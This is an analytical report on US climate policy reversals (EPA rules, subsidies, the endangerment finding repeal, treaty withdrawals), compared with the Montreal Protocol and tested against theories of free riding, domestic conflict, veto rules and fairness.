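Biden's EPA tried again in 2024 with standards based on measures each plant could take on its own site. Coal plants due to operate beyond 2038 would have had to capture 90 per cent of their carbon dioxide from 2032. Trump's EPA repealed most of these standards in September 2026. It argued that West Virginia v. EPA ruled out some of the methods behind them and that the others were unfeasible, according to *Trump EPA Proposes Repeal of Power Plant Endangerment Finding* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity. Together, these objections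 leave a future EPA with few ways to cut a coal plant's emissions substantially.

### Subsidies and their reduction

In April 2021 Biden promised to cut US emissions by 50 to 52 per cent from 2005 levels by 2030, again before he had a law to deliver the cut. In August 2022 Congress passed one, the Inflation Reduction Act, which provided roughly $370 billion for clean energy and climate programmes, including tax credits of up to $7,500 for buyers of electric cars. Because it was a budget bill, it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where it passed by 51 votes to 50.

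The decisive vote for the 2022 law came from Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who held Byrd's old seat. In a 2010 campaign advertisement, he had fired a rifle at a copy of the emissions trading bill. His support for the 2022 law fits Harrison and Sundstrom's view that governments find it much easier to spend money on clean energy than to make companies pay for emissions.

Supporters hoped that the subsidies would be hard to repeal once factories and jobs depended on them, many in Republican districts. In 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders to keep some of the tax credits. But only two House Republicans voted against the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut the subsidies in July 2025. The Senate vote was again 51 to 50. The law ended the credits for electric cars that September. To qualify for credits, wind and solar projects had to begin construction by July 2026 or be operating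 by the end of 2027. Congress kept more of the support for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries.

Grants that the government had already paid out have proved harder to take back, though recipients still can't rely on them. In March 2025 the EPA tried to cancel grants from a clean energy fund under the 2022 law, and Congress repealed the fund that summer. In August 2026 a federal appeals court voted six to four to uphold an order against the cancellation. But *Climate Litigation Updates (August 31, 2026)* (Barry and Tigre, 2026) reports that the court also extended a stay on the part of the order that required payments, so the money was still held up.

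### The repeal of the endangerment finding

On 12 February 2026 the EPA withdrew the endangerment finding and all greenhouse gas standards for road vehicles. Its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) puts the savings at more than $1.3 trillion. But according to modelling in *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a series by the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, repealing the car and power station standards together would sacrifice climate and health benefits worth more than five times the savings.

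The EPA gives three legal grounds for the repeal:

- The Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects.
- Congress has not spoken clearly enough to let the agency regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, as the major questions doctrine requires.
- Limits on US vehicles would be futile, because those vehicles contribute too little to global warming.

The futility argument makes the free-rider problem a legal reason not to regulate. Every country's vehicles produce a small share of global emissions, so the same reasoning would count against nearly every national climate policy. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument, observing that governments rarely solve a large problem in one step. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) objects that the EPA makes emissions look small by dividing them by source, without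 fully assessing the costs and benefits of regulating them.

A court's reasoning will matter more to future presidents than the outcome for today's cars. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program points out that if judges agree the Act gives the EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, no later administration could regulate them under it. Only Congress could then restore that authority. If judges accept only the futility argument, a later EPA could produce a new analysis and start regulating again.

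Health and environmental groups, 18 young people, an electric vehicle association, a trade union and a coalition of states and cities have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. In May, the young people asked the court to suspend the repeal while the case continues (Climate Litigation Database, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*). They estimated that less efficient cars sold in the meantime would add 942 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (Guillén, 2026, *Youth seek to block EPA repeal of climate endangerment finding*).

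Most of the other challengers have tried to slow the case down. In April they asked the court to postpone the main arguments because the EPA had based its futility claim on modelling produced after the public comment period. On 29 July they asked for another 30-day pause. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, a blog post by an opponent of climate regulation, quotes their motion and calls the reason trivial. The complaint about the modelling has some substance, since nobody outside the agency could comment on it. But the challengers may also see little advantage in a quick ruling. Analysts cited in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) expect the case to reach the Supreme Court, where the prospects for the finding are poor. None of the five justices in the Massachusetts v. EPA majority is still on the Court,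 while three of the four dissenters are, according to *From Massachusetts to Major Questions*.

States, health groups and environmental groups have brought separate cases against the repeal of the power station standards. As of 8 December 2026, no court had issued a final ruling on either repeal.

Companies could also lose from the repeal. In 2011 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit by several states against power companies, ruling that Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating greenhouse gases. If the agency no longer has that job, similar lawsuits may become possible again. States may also try to fill the gap with their own rules, although in 2025 Congress cancelled California's permission for three of its stricter vehicle standards. California is contesting that decision in court.

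### Joining and leaving the treaties

US membership of the climate treaties has followed the same changes of president.

| Date | National policy | International commitment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | House passes Waxman–Markey | – |
| January 2010 | Senate has not voted | Pledge of a 17 per cent cut by 2020, subject to the expected law |
| July 2010 | Senate leaders drop the cap | – |
| 2015 | EPA issues the Clean Power Plan | Pledge of a 26 to 28 per cent cut by 2025 |
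| 2016 | Supreme Court suspends the plan (9 February) | Obama joins the Paris Agreement by executive act (3 September) |
| 2019 | EPA repeals the plan | Trump gives notice that the US will leave Paris (4 November) |
| 4 November 2020 | – | First exit from Paris takes effect |
| 2021 | – | Biden rejoins Paris (20 January, effective 19 February) |
| 2022 | Supreme Court limits the EPA's powers; Congress passes large subsidies | – |
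| 2025 | Congress cuts the subsidies | Trump gives notice again (27 January) |
| 27 January 2026 | – | Second exit from Paris takes effect |
| February 2026 | EPA withdraws the endangerment finding (12 February) | Trump gives notice that the US will leave the UNFCCC (27 February) |
| September 2026 | EPA repeals most power station standards | – |
| 27 February 2027 | – | Exit from the UNFCCC takes effect |

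The first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement was slow because a country cannot give notice until it has been a party for three years, and withdrawal then takes another year. The agreement entered into force four days before Trump won the 2016 election, so the United States remained a party until the day after the 2020 election, which Biden won. By January 2025, more than three years had passed since Biden rejoined, so the second withdrawal took only a year. The waiting period delays a successor's withdrawal longest when a president joins shortly before leaving office.

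### The Senate's role in leaving and rejoining

The US Constitution does not specify how the country may leave a treaty. Supporters of presidential power argue that the Senate's consent permits a president to ratify a treaty without obliging him to, so he should also be free to end it. Opponents reply that treaties are part of the "supreme Law of the Land" and that no president can repeal a law alone. They also find it odd that joining a treaty should require 67 votes when all 100 senators are present, while leaving it requires no Senate vote.

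The majority view favours the president, but with conditions. Contributors to Just Security cite the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential summary by legal scholars, under which the president can withdraw only if the treaty's own rules allow it and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor an act of Congress restricts it.

When the Supreme Court declined to rule on President Carter's withdrawal from the Taiwan treaty, four justices thought the question was a political one for Congress and the president to settle. Justice Powell thought it was too early to decide because Congress had not formally opposed Carter. A court might therefore be more willing to hear a case if Congress had acted. In 2023 Congress passed a law that prevents a president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress has never given the UNFCCC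 similar protection.

Rejoining would be simple under international law. Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, said the "doors remain open" in his statement *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026). A country must belong to the UNFCCC before it can join the Paris Agreement. If a president took office on 20 January 2029 and applied to rejoin the UNFCCC that day, membership would begin on 20 April. Joining Paris would take another 30 days, so the United States would be back in both by about 20 May. Biden needed only 30 days in 2021 because the country had stayed in the UNFCCC.

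According to analysis in Just Security, a president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote because the Senate's 1992 resolution remains in effect unless the Senate repeals it. The resolution had no expiry date, and presidents have sometimes waited years to ratify a treaty that the Senate had approved. An opponent could answer that the Senate consented to joining only once, which President George H.W. Bush did in 1992, and that withdrawal ended that consent. No court has settled the question. A president could also ask the Senate for new consent, seek approval from both houses through ordinary legislation, or try to rejoin on presidential authority alone.

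For a president who could not win a new Senate vote, the 1992 resolution would be the safest basis for rejoining the UNFCCC. But researchers at Resources for the Future warn that lawsuits over withdrawal or re-entry could leave US membership uncertain well beyond Trump's term. If no other country leaves, the United States will be the only UN member outside the UNFCCC.

The Senate's consent did very little to protect the US commitment to the UNFCCC. The Senate approved the convention by a unanimous voice vote in 1992 and never voted on the Paris Agreement, yet Trump is withdrawing the United States from the convention the same way he withdrew it from Paris, by sending a letter and waiting a year. Consent has not ensured compliance either, since the United States failed to submit a compulsory emissions report in 2025. The United States did stay in the convention during Trump's first term, when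 it left Paris, and the 1992 vote may partly explain this. A simpler explanation is that the UNFCCC required so little that he had less reason to leave.

### The effect on projected emissions

Estimates of the extra emissions depend on assumptions about fuel prices, electricity demand and the cost of clean technology. The REPEAT Project, a Princeton-led modelling group, estimated in July 2025 that the subsidy cuts would add about 470 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035. Environmental Defense Fund's *Weakening Climate Protections Will Increase Pollution* estimates that the repeal of the endangerment finding and the vehicle standards will add between 7.5 and 18 billion tonnes by 2055, or about 260 to 620 million tonnes a year on average over 29 years. The group is suing the EPA over the repeal, so its figures warrant some caution.

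The two estimates add up to about 0.7 to 1.1 billion tonnes a year, or 12 to 18 per cent of current US emissions of roughly 6 billion tonnes. This sum is crude because it leaves out the power station standards and adds an average over three decades to a figure for a single year. It may also count some emissions twice, because both the subsidies and the vehicle standards encouraged people to buy electric cars.

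Forecasts for the whole economy give a similar result. In 2024 the research firm Rhodium Group expected US emissions in 2035 to be 38 to 56 per cent below the 2005 level, but in 2025 it expected them to be only 26 to 35 per cent below. The difference is 12 percentage points at the lower end and 21 at the upper end, or roughly 0.8 to 1.4 billion tonnes a year. Some of the difference reflects new assumptions about energy markets rather than changes in policy.

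US emissions would still fall on these projections, because wind, solar and gas continue to replace coal and some states have their own climate laws. But by the mid-2030s the reversals would probably add emissions equal to between 1 and 2.5 per cent of today's global total. Even the cuts in Rhodium's 2024 forecast fell short of the last US pledge under the Paris Agreement, which Biden submitted a month before he left office. It promised a cut of 61 to 66 per cent by 2035.

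## The Montreal Protocol: national bans that were followed by a binding treaty

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, which governments adopted in 1987, is the closest equivalent to the treaty that climate negotiators never got. Every country belongs to it, and its limits are legally binding on rich and poor countries alike. The US Senate approved it with no votes against. It also followed national regulation, since the United States had banned the main ozone-destroying chemicals from most spray cans in 1978.

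Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers used in aerosols, refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, which absorb most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. A thinner ozone layer leads to more skin cancer, more cataracts and poorer harvests.

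### The American ban and the European cap

Spray cans accounted for roughly half of American CFC use in the mid-1970s. Many consumers stopped buying them after the chemists' warning, and in 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs from nearly all aerosols, with exceptions for products such as asthma inhalers. Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans.

The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, did much less. In 1980 it capped its members' capacity to make the two main CFCs and told them to cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 per cent. The cap still let output grow, because European factories were running well below capacity. Britain and France, which had large CFC exporters, opposed anything stricter.

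For several years these rules made a treaty harder to negotiate. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosols, which they had already imposed at home. The Europeans proposed a worldwide cap on production capacity, like the one they already had. Each side wanted the other to bear the cost of changing. The Vienna Convention of 1985 therefore committed its members to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. By then, growing use in refrigeration, foams and electronics had largely cancelled out the effect of the aerosol bans on world production.

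### The lawsuit and DuPont's change of position

The threat of a second round of American rules did more to bring about the treaty than the first round had. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA to regulate any substance that might reasonably be expected to damage the ozone layer and so endanger health or welfare. In 1980 the agency announced that it was considering further limits on CFCs, but the Reagan administration let the plan lapse. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued in 1984. The settlement required the EPA to propose new rules by May 1987, or explain why none were needed, and to make a final decision that November.

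American manufacturers might now face limits that would not apply to their European and Japanese competitors. DuPont, the largest of them, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had long argued that the science was too uncertain to justify regulation. In September 1986 the industry's lobby group said it could accept an international limit on the growth of production. DuPont also backed a global limit, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

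DuPont's motives are still in dispute. European competitors suspected it already had substitutes and wanted a treaty to create demand for them. The new chemicals would certainly sell at higher prices, and CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of the company's revenue, so it had little to lose. But DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of regulation receded, which suggests it was reacting to the threat rather than following a long-term plan.

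In 1986 the company accepted a limit on growth but still opposed a phase-out, a smaller shift than later accounts sometimes imply. It did not promise to stop making CFCs until 24 March 1988, six months after governments had signed the treaty. By then a NASA-led scientific panel had found ozone losses over the populated northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica.

### The 1987 negotiations

The Reagan administration was divided. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel became notorious for reportedly suggesting that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. But the president's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that the benefits of controls far exceeded the costs, and Reagan approved a strong negotiating position. In June 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging him to keep it. Ten years later, before Kyoto, the Senate used the Byrd–Hagel resolution to warn President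 Clinton against signing.

British scientists had reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, which made the negotiations more urgent. But researchers had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole, and the negotiators relied mainly on models of gradual global ozone loss. The United States first asked for a cut of up to 95 per cent, and the Europeans asked for a freeze. On 16 September 1987 they agreed on a 50 per cent cut.

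The Senate gave its consent on 14 March 1988 by 83 votes to 0. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, sixteen months after its adoption, whereas Kyoto took more than seven years.

### Phased limits

The original protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used mainly in fire extinguishers. Industrialised countries had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from mid-1993 and to 50 per cent from mid-1998.

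The treaty defines "consumption" as production plus imports minus exports, so governments need figures only from chemical plants and customs offices and do not have to measure leaks from millions of fridges. It also limits production separately. Each chemical is weighted by the damage it does, so a tonne of CFC-113, a solvent, counts as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11. A country can cut whichever CFCs are cheapest to replace, as long as the weighted total stays within its limit.

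### Trade restrictions on non-members

From 1990 members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as air conditioners. A country outside the treaty was exempt from these restrictions if it could prove that it respected the treaty's limits.

These rules changed the usual incentive to free ride. While a country that stayed out of Kyoto could still sell its steel to members, a country outside the Montreal Protocol lost suppliers and customers, and its losses grew with each new member. If it made no CFCs itself, it could be left with no legal supply. The threat was credible because members gained from carrying it out, by keeping competitors' cheap CFCs out of their markets.

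The treaty is more lenient with members that miss a limit. In 1995 Russia told the other members that it could not end CFC production on time. They restricted its exports, while international donors paid to close its factories, and production stopped in 2000. These restrictions and funding worked better than Kyoto's penalty, a deduction from a country's future emissions allowance, which Canada avoided by leaving.

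### Delayed schedules and the fund

Developing countries got ten extra years to meet each limit if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person. The delay did not satisfy China and India, which planned to make millions of refrigerators and saw no reason to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 governments meeting in London agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, with up to $240 million for its first three years if both countries joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

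The fund pays the "incremental cost" of switching. For example, if new equipment costs a fridge factory $3 million but saves it $1 million in running costs, the fund can cover the remaining $2 million (invented figures). Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its committee, and a decision needs support from both groups. The climate treaties also provide for money to poorer countries, but without ever tying it so closely to a binding limit on the recipient.

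The sums remain small. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, which calls the total "adequate". The treaty's technical panel had estimated a need of between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks, so the agreed total covers about 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need.

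### Adjustments without new ratification

Members can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limit binds every member six months after formal notification, including any that voted against it, and doesn't need to be ratified. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which countries must ratify.

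Governments have used the rule repeatedly, and always by consensus. In 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. By approving the protocol in 1988, the Senate in effect also accepted later limits that it would never vote on. Kyoto had no such rule, so its second set of targets needed a new round of ratification, which took eight years.

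The first limits could therefore be modest. A 50 per cent cut would not have saved the ozone layer, but it brought governments and companies into a system that they could tighten as the science became clearer and substitutes cheaper.

### The state of the ozone layer

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. Scientists assess the results for the treaty's members every four years. In 2022 they expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, as summarized in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2026 assessment, which is appearing in stages, may revise these dates.

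The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. Weather can hide the recovery in any one year. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements, averaging 25 million square kilometres. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. A NASA-affiliated scientist estimated that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

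The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw materials, or "feedstocks", for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* that both assumptions were wrong. They project losses of 3.6 per cent, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the mid-latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that governments discussed feedstocks in 2025 but postponed a decision.

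Cheating has also occurred. In 2018 scientists reported, based on air measurements, that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although no country had reported making any. Other researchers traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened its inspections, and emissions soon fell again.

CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the ozone treaty has probably limited warming more than Kyoto did. The original controls will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, according to an estimate cited by IISD, a Canadian research institute.

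### Whether substitutes made the treaty easy

A common explanation for the protocol's success is that industry already had substitutes for CFCs. This is true of spray cans. Propane and butane were available as propellants in the 1970s and cost less than CFCs, and consumers could switch to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. The American ban of 1978 therefore cost little. HCFC-22, which damages ozone less than CFCs do, was already common in air conditioners.

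For most other uses, companies had identified possible substitutes but were not yet selling them. Chemists had long known of HFC-134a, which later replaced CFCs in fridges and car air conditioners, but nobody made it in commercial quantities in 1987. Manufacturers still had to test its toxicity, develop lubricants that worked with it and build factories. They began joint safety tests within months of the treaty's adoption, and the first large plants opened in the early 1990s. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113 and had considered it very hard to replace. After 1987 they found they could use water or solvents made from citrus fruit, and some changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning.

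The availability of substitutes thus explains the first national ban better than it explains the treaty. DuPont itself said in 1986 that the obstacle was the lack of a market rather than the chemistry, and regulation created that market. Some of this research might have gone ahead anyway after the discovery of the ozone hole, but companies would have had less reason to hurry while CFCs remained legal and cheap.

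The negotiators had an important advantage because they could expect substitutes within a few years and a failure would have affected a limited number of products. Magraw (2008), then president of the Center for International Environmental Law, stresses that climate change is caused by a much broader set of activities and that governments need a much larger range of measures to deal with it.

### Sunstein's comparison with Kyoto

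Orszag and Dinan (2008) note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States led the talks on ozone while Britain held back, and that the two countries' roles were reversed on climate change. General American hostility to environmental treaties cannot explain this reversal. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein looked instead at what each treaty offered the United States.

*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) uses estimates in which the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits far greater than its costs, while Kyoto would cost the country much more than it gained. It adds that for the United States and some other countries, protecting the ozone layer was worthwhile even if nobody else did it. If a cut in emissions brings a country $3 billion in benefits, the country gains by acting alone when the cut costs $1 billion, but has a reason to wait for others when it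 costs $10 billion. Protecting the ozone layer was cheap enough for the United States to gain by acting alone, so it was much less tempted to free ride.

The Kyoto side of the comparison is less secure. It rests on a model from around 2000 by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, in which a tonne of carbon dioxide did only a few dollars' worth of damage. In 2023 the EPA put the worldwide damage at about $190 a tonne. The result also depends on whose damage counts. Suppose that it costs $50 to avoid a tonne and that a tenth of the damage occurs in the United States:

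- If a tonne does $20 of damage worldwide, the cut is not worth making on any count.
- If it does $190 of damage, the cut is worth $190 to the world but only $19 to the United States.

Newer damage estimates would therefore change the assessment of Kyoto more for the world than for the United States alone. President Trump's first administration, which counted only damage inside the country, put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at between $1 and $7.

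Even if the United States counts only its own costs and benefits, a treaty can be worthwhile if American cuts lead other countries to cut too, because the United States benefits from their cuts. The estimated American benefit from Kyoto was low partly because the treaty required no emissions cuts from China or India. A treaty that covered all major emitters would have looked better even with the old damage estimates.

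The figures for ozone are also uncertain. Most of the estimated benefit came from avoided skin cancer deaths, many of them in the 22nd century, and depended on the value analysts gave to each life. But the benefits exceeded the costs by so much that even large errors would not have changed the conclusion.

Sunstein concludes that the United States will not join a climate treaty until the perceived balance of costs and benefits improves greatly. In his reply, Magraw questions whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable and argues that governments may act on other grounds. Sunstein's account fits the American record on both treaties but is less useful for Europe, where governments ratified Kyoto partly for the sake of their relations with the EU.

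### The Kigali Amendment

Many of the products that replaced CFCs use hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These do not harm the ozone layer, but some of them warm the planet thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016, in the Rwandan capital, the protocol's members agreed to reduce them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives the schedules, which measure each cut against a country's own baseline:

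| Group | Limits begin | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2019 | 85 per cent by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80 per cent by 2045 |
| India, Gulf states and some others | 2028 | 85 per cent by 2047 |

The secretariat expected that, without the amendment, HFC emissions would rise from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. It estimates that the cuts will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all countries have met their first targets. Measured emissions of one very potent gas, HFC-23, are still higher than countries report, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

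By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica. The United States was one of them. The Senate consented in September 2022 with the support of some Republicans, which was necessary for a two-thirds majority because Democrats and their allies held only 50 seats. Two years earlier, Congress had ordered an 85 per cent cut in HFCs in a spending bill that Trump signed, although it had failed to pass any limit on carbon dioxide.

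American industry wanted the amendment because companies such as Honeywell and Chemours, formerly part of DuPont, had developed replacements for HFCs and expected to sell them abroad. From 2033 the amendment will restrict trade in HFCs with countries that have not ratified it, which could have shut American manufacturers out of foreign markets. The domestic law was already in force, so ratification added little cost at home.

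The amendment also came much closer than Kyoto to meeting the Senate's old condition on developing countries. It sets binding, scheduled limits for China and India, although they start later than the American ones. Senators were still unhappy with China's place in the slower group, and when they gave their consent, they declared that China should no longer count as a developing country.

The choice of treaty also helped. The secretariat argues that limits on production and consumption suited HFCs better than the UNFCCC's emissions controls, because substitutes existed for many uses. Governments could also rely on a fund, a reporting system and trade rules that had worked for decades. Refrigerant makers can sell a substitute when a chemical is phased out, but coal, oil and gas companies have no comparable replacement to sell and would lose most of their market under a similar phase-out.

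## Four explanations for the missing climate treaty, tested against the cases

Every country accepted binding limits on CFCs, but no comparable treaty limits carbon dioxide. The usual explanations fall into four groups, and each predicts a different pattern:

- If free riding is the main obstacle, climate treaties will have few members or ask little of them, unless they penalise countries that stay out.
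- If the obstacle is conflict within countries, a government's policy will change when power changes hands at home, and will depend much less on what other governments do.
- If voting rules are to blame, a treaty will fail where a small minority can block it and succeed where a majority decides.
- If governments cannot agree on what is fair, poor countries will refuse limits until rich ones carry more of the cost, and rich countries will refuse to go first.

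### Free riding and the self-enforcing agreement

No world government exists to make countries join a treaty or obey it, so a treaty can last only if no member would gain by leaving. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how many countries such a "self-enforcing" agreement can include.

Suppose that there are 190 identical countries. A cut costs the country that makes it 10 and brings every country, including that one, a benefit of 3. Treaty members decide together whether to cut, and do so only if it leaves them better off. As in the example of Snidal's k-group, which had the same proportions, three countries would lose by cutting and four would gain. Barrett's model also shows why the group stops at four:

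- With four members, each gains 2. If one leaves, the other three stop cutting and it gets nothing, so all four stay.
- With five members, each gains 5. But if one leaves, the other four carry on, and the country that left receives 12 without paying anything. It is better off outside.

The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here 10 divided by 3 is 3.33, so four of the 190 countries cut emissions. The combined gain to all 190 is then 2,240, about 2 per cent of the 106,400 they would gain if every country cut.

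Under this formula, if a cut costs the country making it 149 and gives every country a benefit of 1, a treaty can hold 150 members. But when all 150 cut, each has a net gain of only 1. Barrett concludes that very large self-enforcing treaties are possible only when there is little to gain from them.

He also finds that assuming countries always obey the treaties they have joined doesn't change the number of members, so the difficulty is getting countries to join and stay. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* distinguishes three incentives that a climate treaty must give countries: to ratify a demanding commitment, to remain members, and to comply. Kyoto gave the United States too little reason to ratify and Canada too little reason to remain, but every country that stayed complied.

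Other models give similar results. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) finds that under common assumptions at most three countries will join an agreement. He also explains why shallow agreements attract more members, which fits the Paris Agreement.

The model's exact numbers deserve little weight, because real countries differ greatly in size and can choose how much to cut. A laboratory game designed to match Barrett's assumptions also gave his predictions very limited support. The model is more useful for explaining why a treaty's membership might stop growing long before every country has joined.

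### The threshold experiments

Free riding should be less tempting if everyone knows exactly how much pollution would cause a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played for money in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and each player received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost an average of €15. Players announced nonbinding targets and pledges before they contributed.

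Half of the groups knew that they needed 150 chips, and 18 of these 20 avoided the loss. The other 20 knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and all of them suffered the loss. They had proposed higher targets than the groups with a known threshold, about 167 chips on average instead of 150, but contributed only about 79.

The incentives explain the difference. If a group has 149 chips and knows that it needs 150, one more chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold is uncertain, each chip after the first hundred lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the usual €0.05. The chip therefore costs its buyer €1 and is worth €0.20 to them, although it is worth €2 to the whole group.

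Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation survives when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and fails when the range is wide. Even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold, according to the survey of later experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

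These results may explain why governments agree on a goal such as 2°C and then promise too little to reach it. Scientists cannot say exactly how much warming would trigger a catastrophe, and agreeing on a target does not remove that uncertainty. But the subjects were students, as in the experiments on pledge and review, and students are only a rough stand-in for governments.

### The dispute over domestic conflict

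The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger reject free riding as the main explanation. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), they argue that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and whether or not a treaty restrains free riders. They argue that policy depends instead on the balance between winners and losers at home. A coal company knows what a carbon price would cost it and will fight hard to stop one, while the people who would benefit are scattered and many are not yet born.

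Aklin and Mildenberger tested the free-riding explanation by checking two predictions, that governments match one another's policies and that they do nothing without a treaty. In *Comment* (2023), Kennard and Schnakenberg objected that standard models of collective action imply neither prediction.

Two of the models support them. In Barrett's model, a country outside the treaty does best by not cutting emissions, however many others cut. In *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015), a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the worldwide damage from a tonne of CO2. If a tonne does $190 of damage, as the US government estimated in 2023, a country with a tenth of world output would charge $19 a tonne without any treaty.

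Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintained in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that the evidence was still missing. The objection protects the theory of free riding from their test, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because the theory then allows for both inaction and modest action.

A better test is how much governments do. The EU produces roughly a sixth of world output, so by Nordhaus's formula it would charge about $32 a tonne if it considered only its own interests. An EU allowance cost about €75 in June 2026, more than twice as much. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the emissions trading system covers only about 40 per cent of the EU's emissions and estimates of climate damage vary enormously.

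Melnick, a political scientist at New York University, finds that countries' climate efforts tend to rise together. This counts against the simplest version of free riding, in which countries do less when others do more. It does not prove that governments copy one another, since cheaper solar panels or a wish to join the EU could also lead several of them to do more at once.

Some scholars extend the domestic account to owners of property threatened by climate change, whom they expect to lobby for stricter policy. An essay published by E-International Relations questions how much influence these owners have. If they had much, the low-lying Netherlands should be a leader on climate policy, but the essay describes it as lukewarm.

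Free riding and domestic conflict can also reinforce each other. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* points out that the costs of climate policy fall heavily on fossil fuel producers, who pass them on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy. A government that overcomes this opposition loses support at home, while most of the benefit goes to people in other countries, who cannot vote for it.

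### Veto rules and fairness

Voting rules determine how much opposition is enough to stop a treaty. In the United States, 34 senators can block one, and at UN climate conferences a few governments can prevent a decision, as they did in Copenhagen. The EU offers the best evidence that such rules matter. Its proposed carbon tax failed when every member state had a veto, but its emissions trading system passed under a rule that let no single country block it. The comparison is imperfect because the trading system also gave companies free allowances.

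Majority voting would help less at the UN, because a majority could adopt the text of a climate treaty but could not make the minority ratify it. Nordhaus calls this the Westphalian dilemma, after the 1648 treaty that he credits with establishing the principle of national sovereignty.

Disputes over fairness are partly about which emissions to count. The United States has produced roughly a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels so far but produces only about an eighth of today's greenhouse gas emissions. India's shares are about 3 and 7 per cent. Dividing a global cut by current rather than past emissions would therefore roughly halve the American share and more than double India's.

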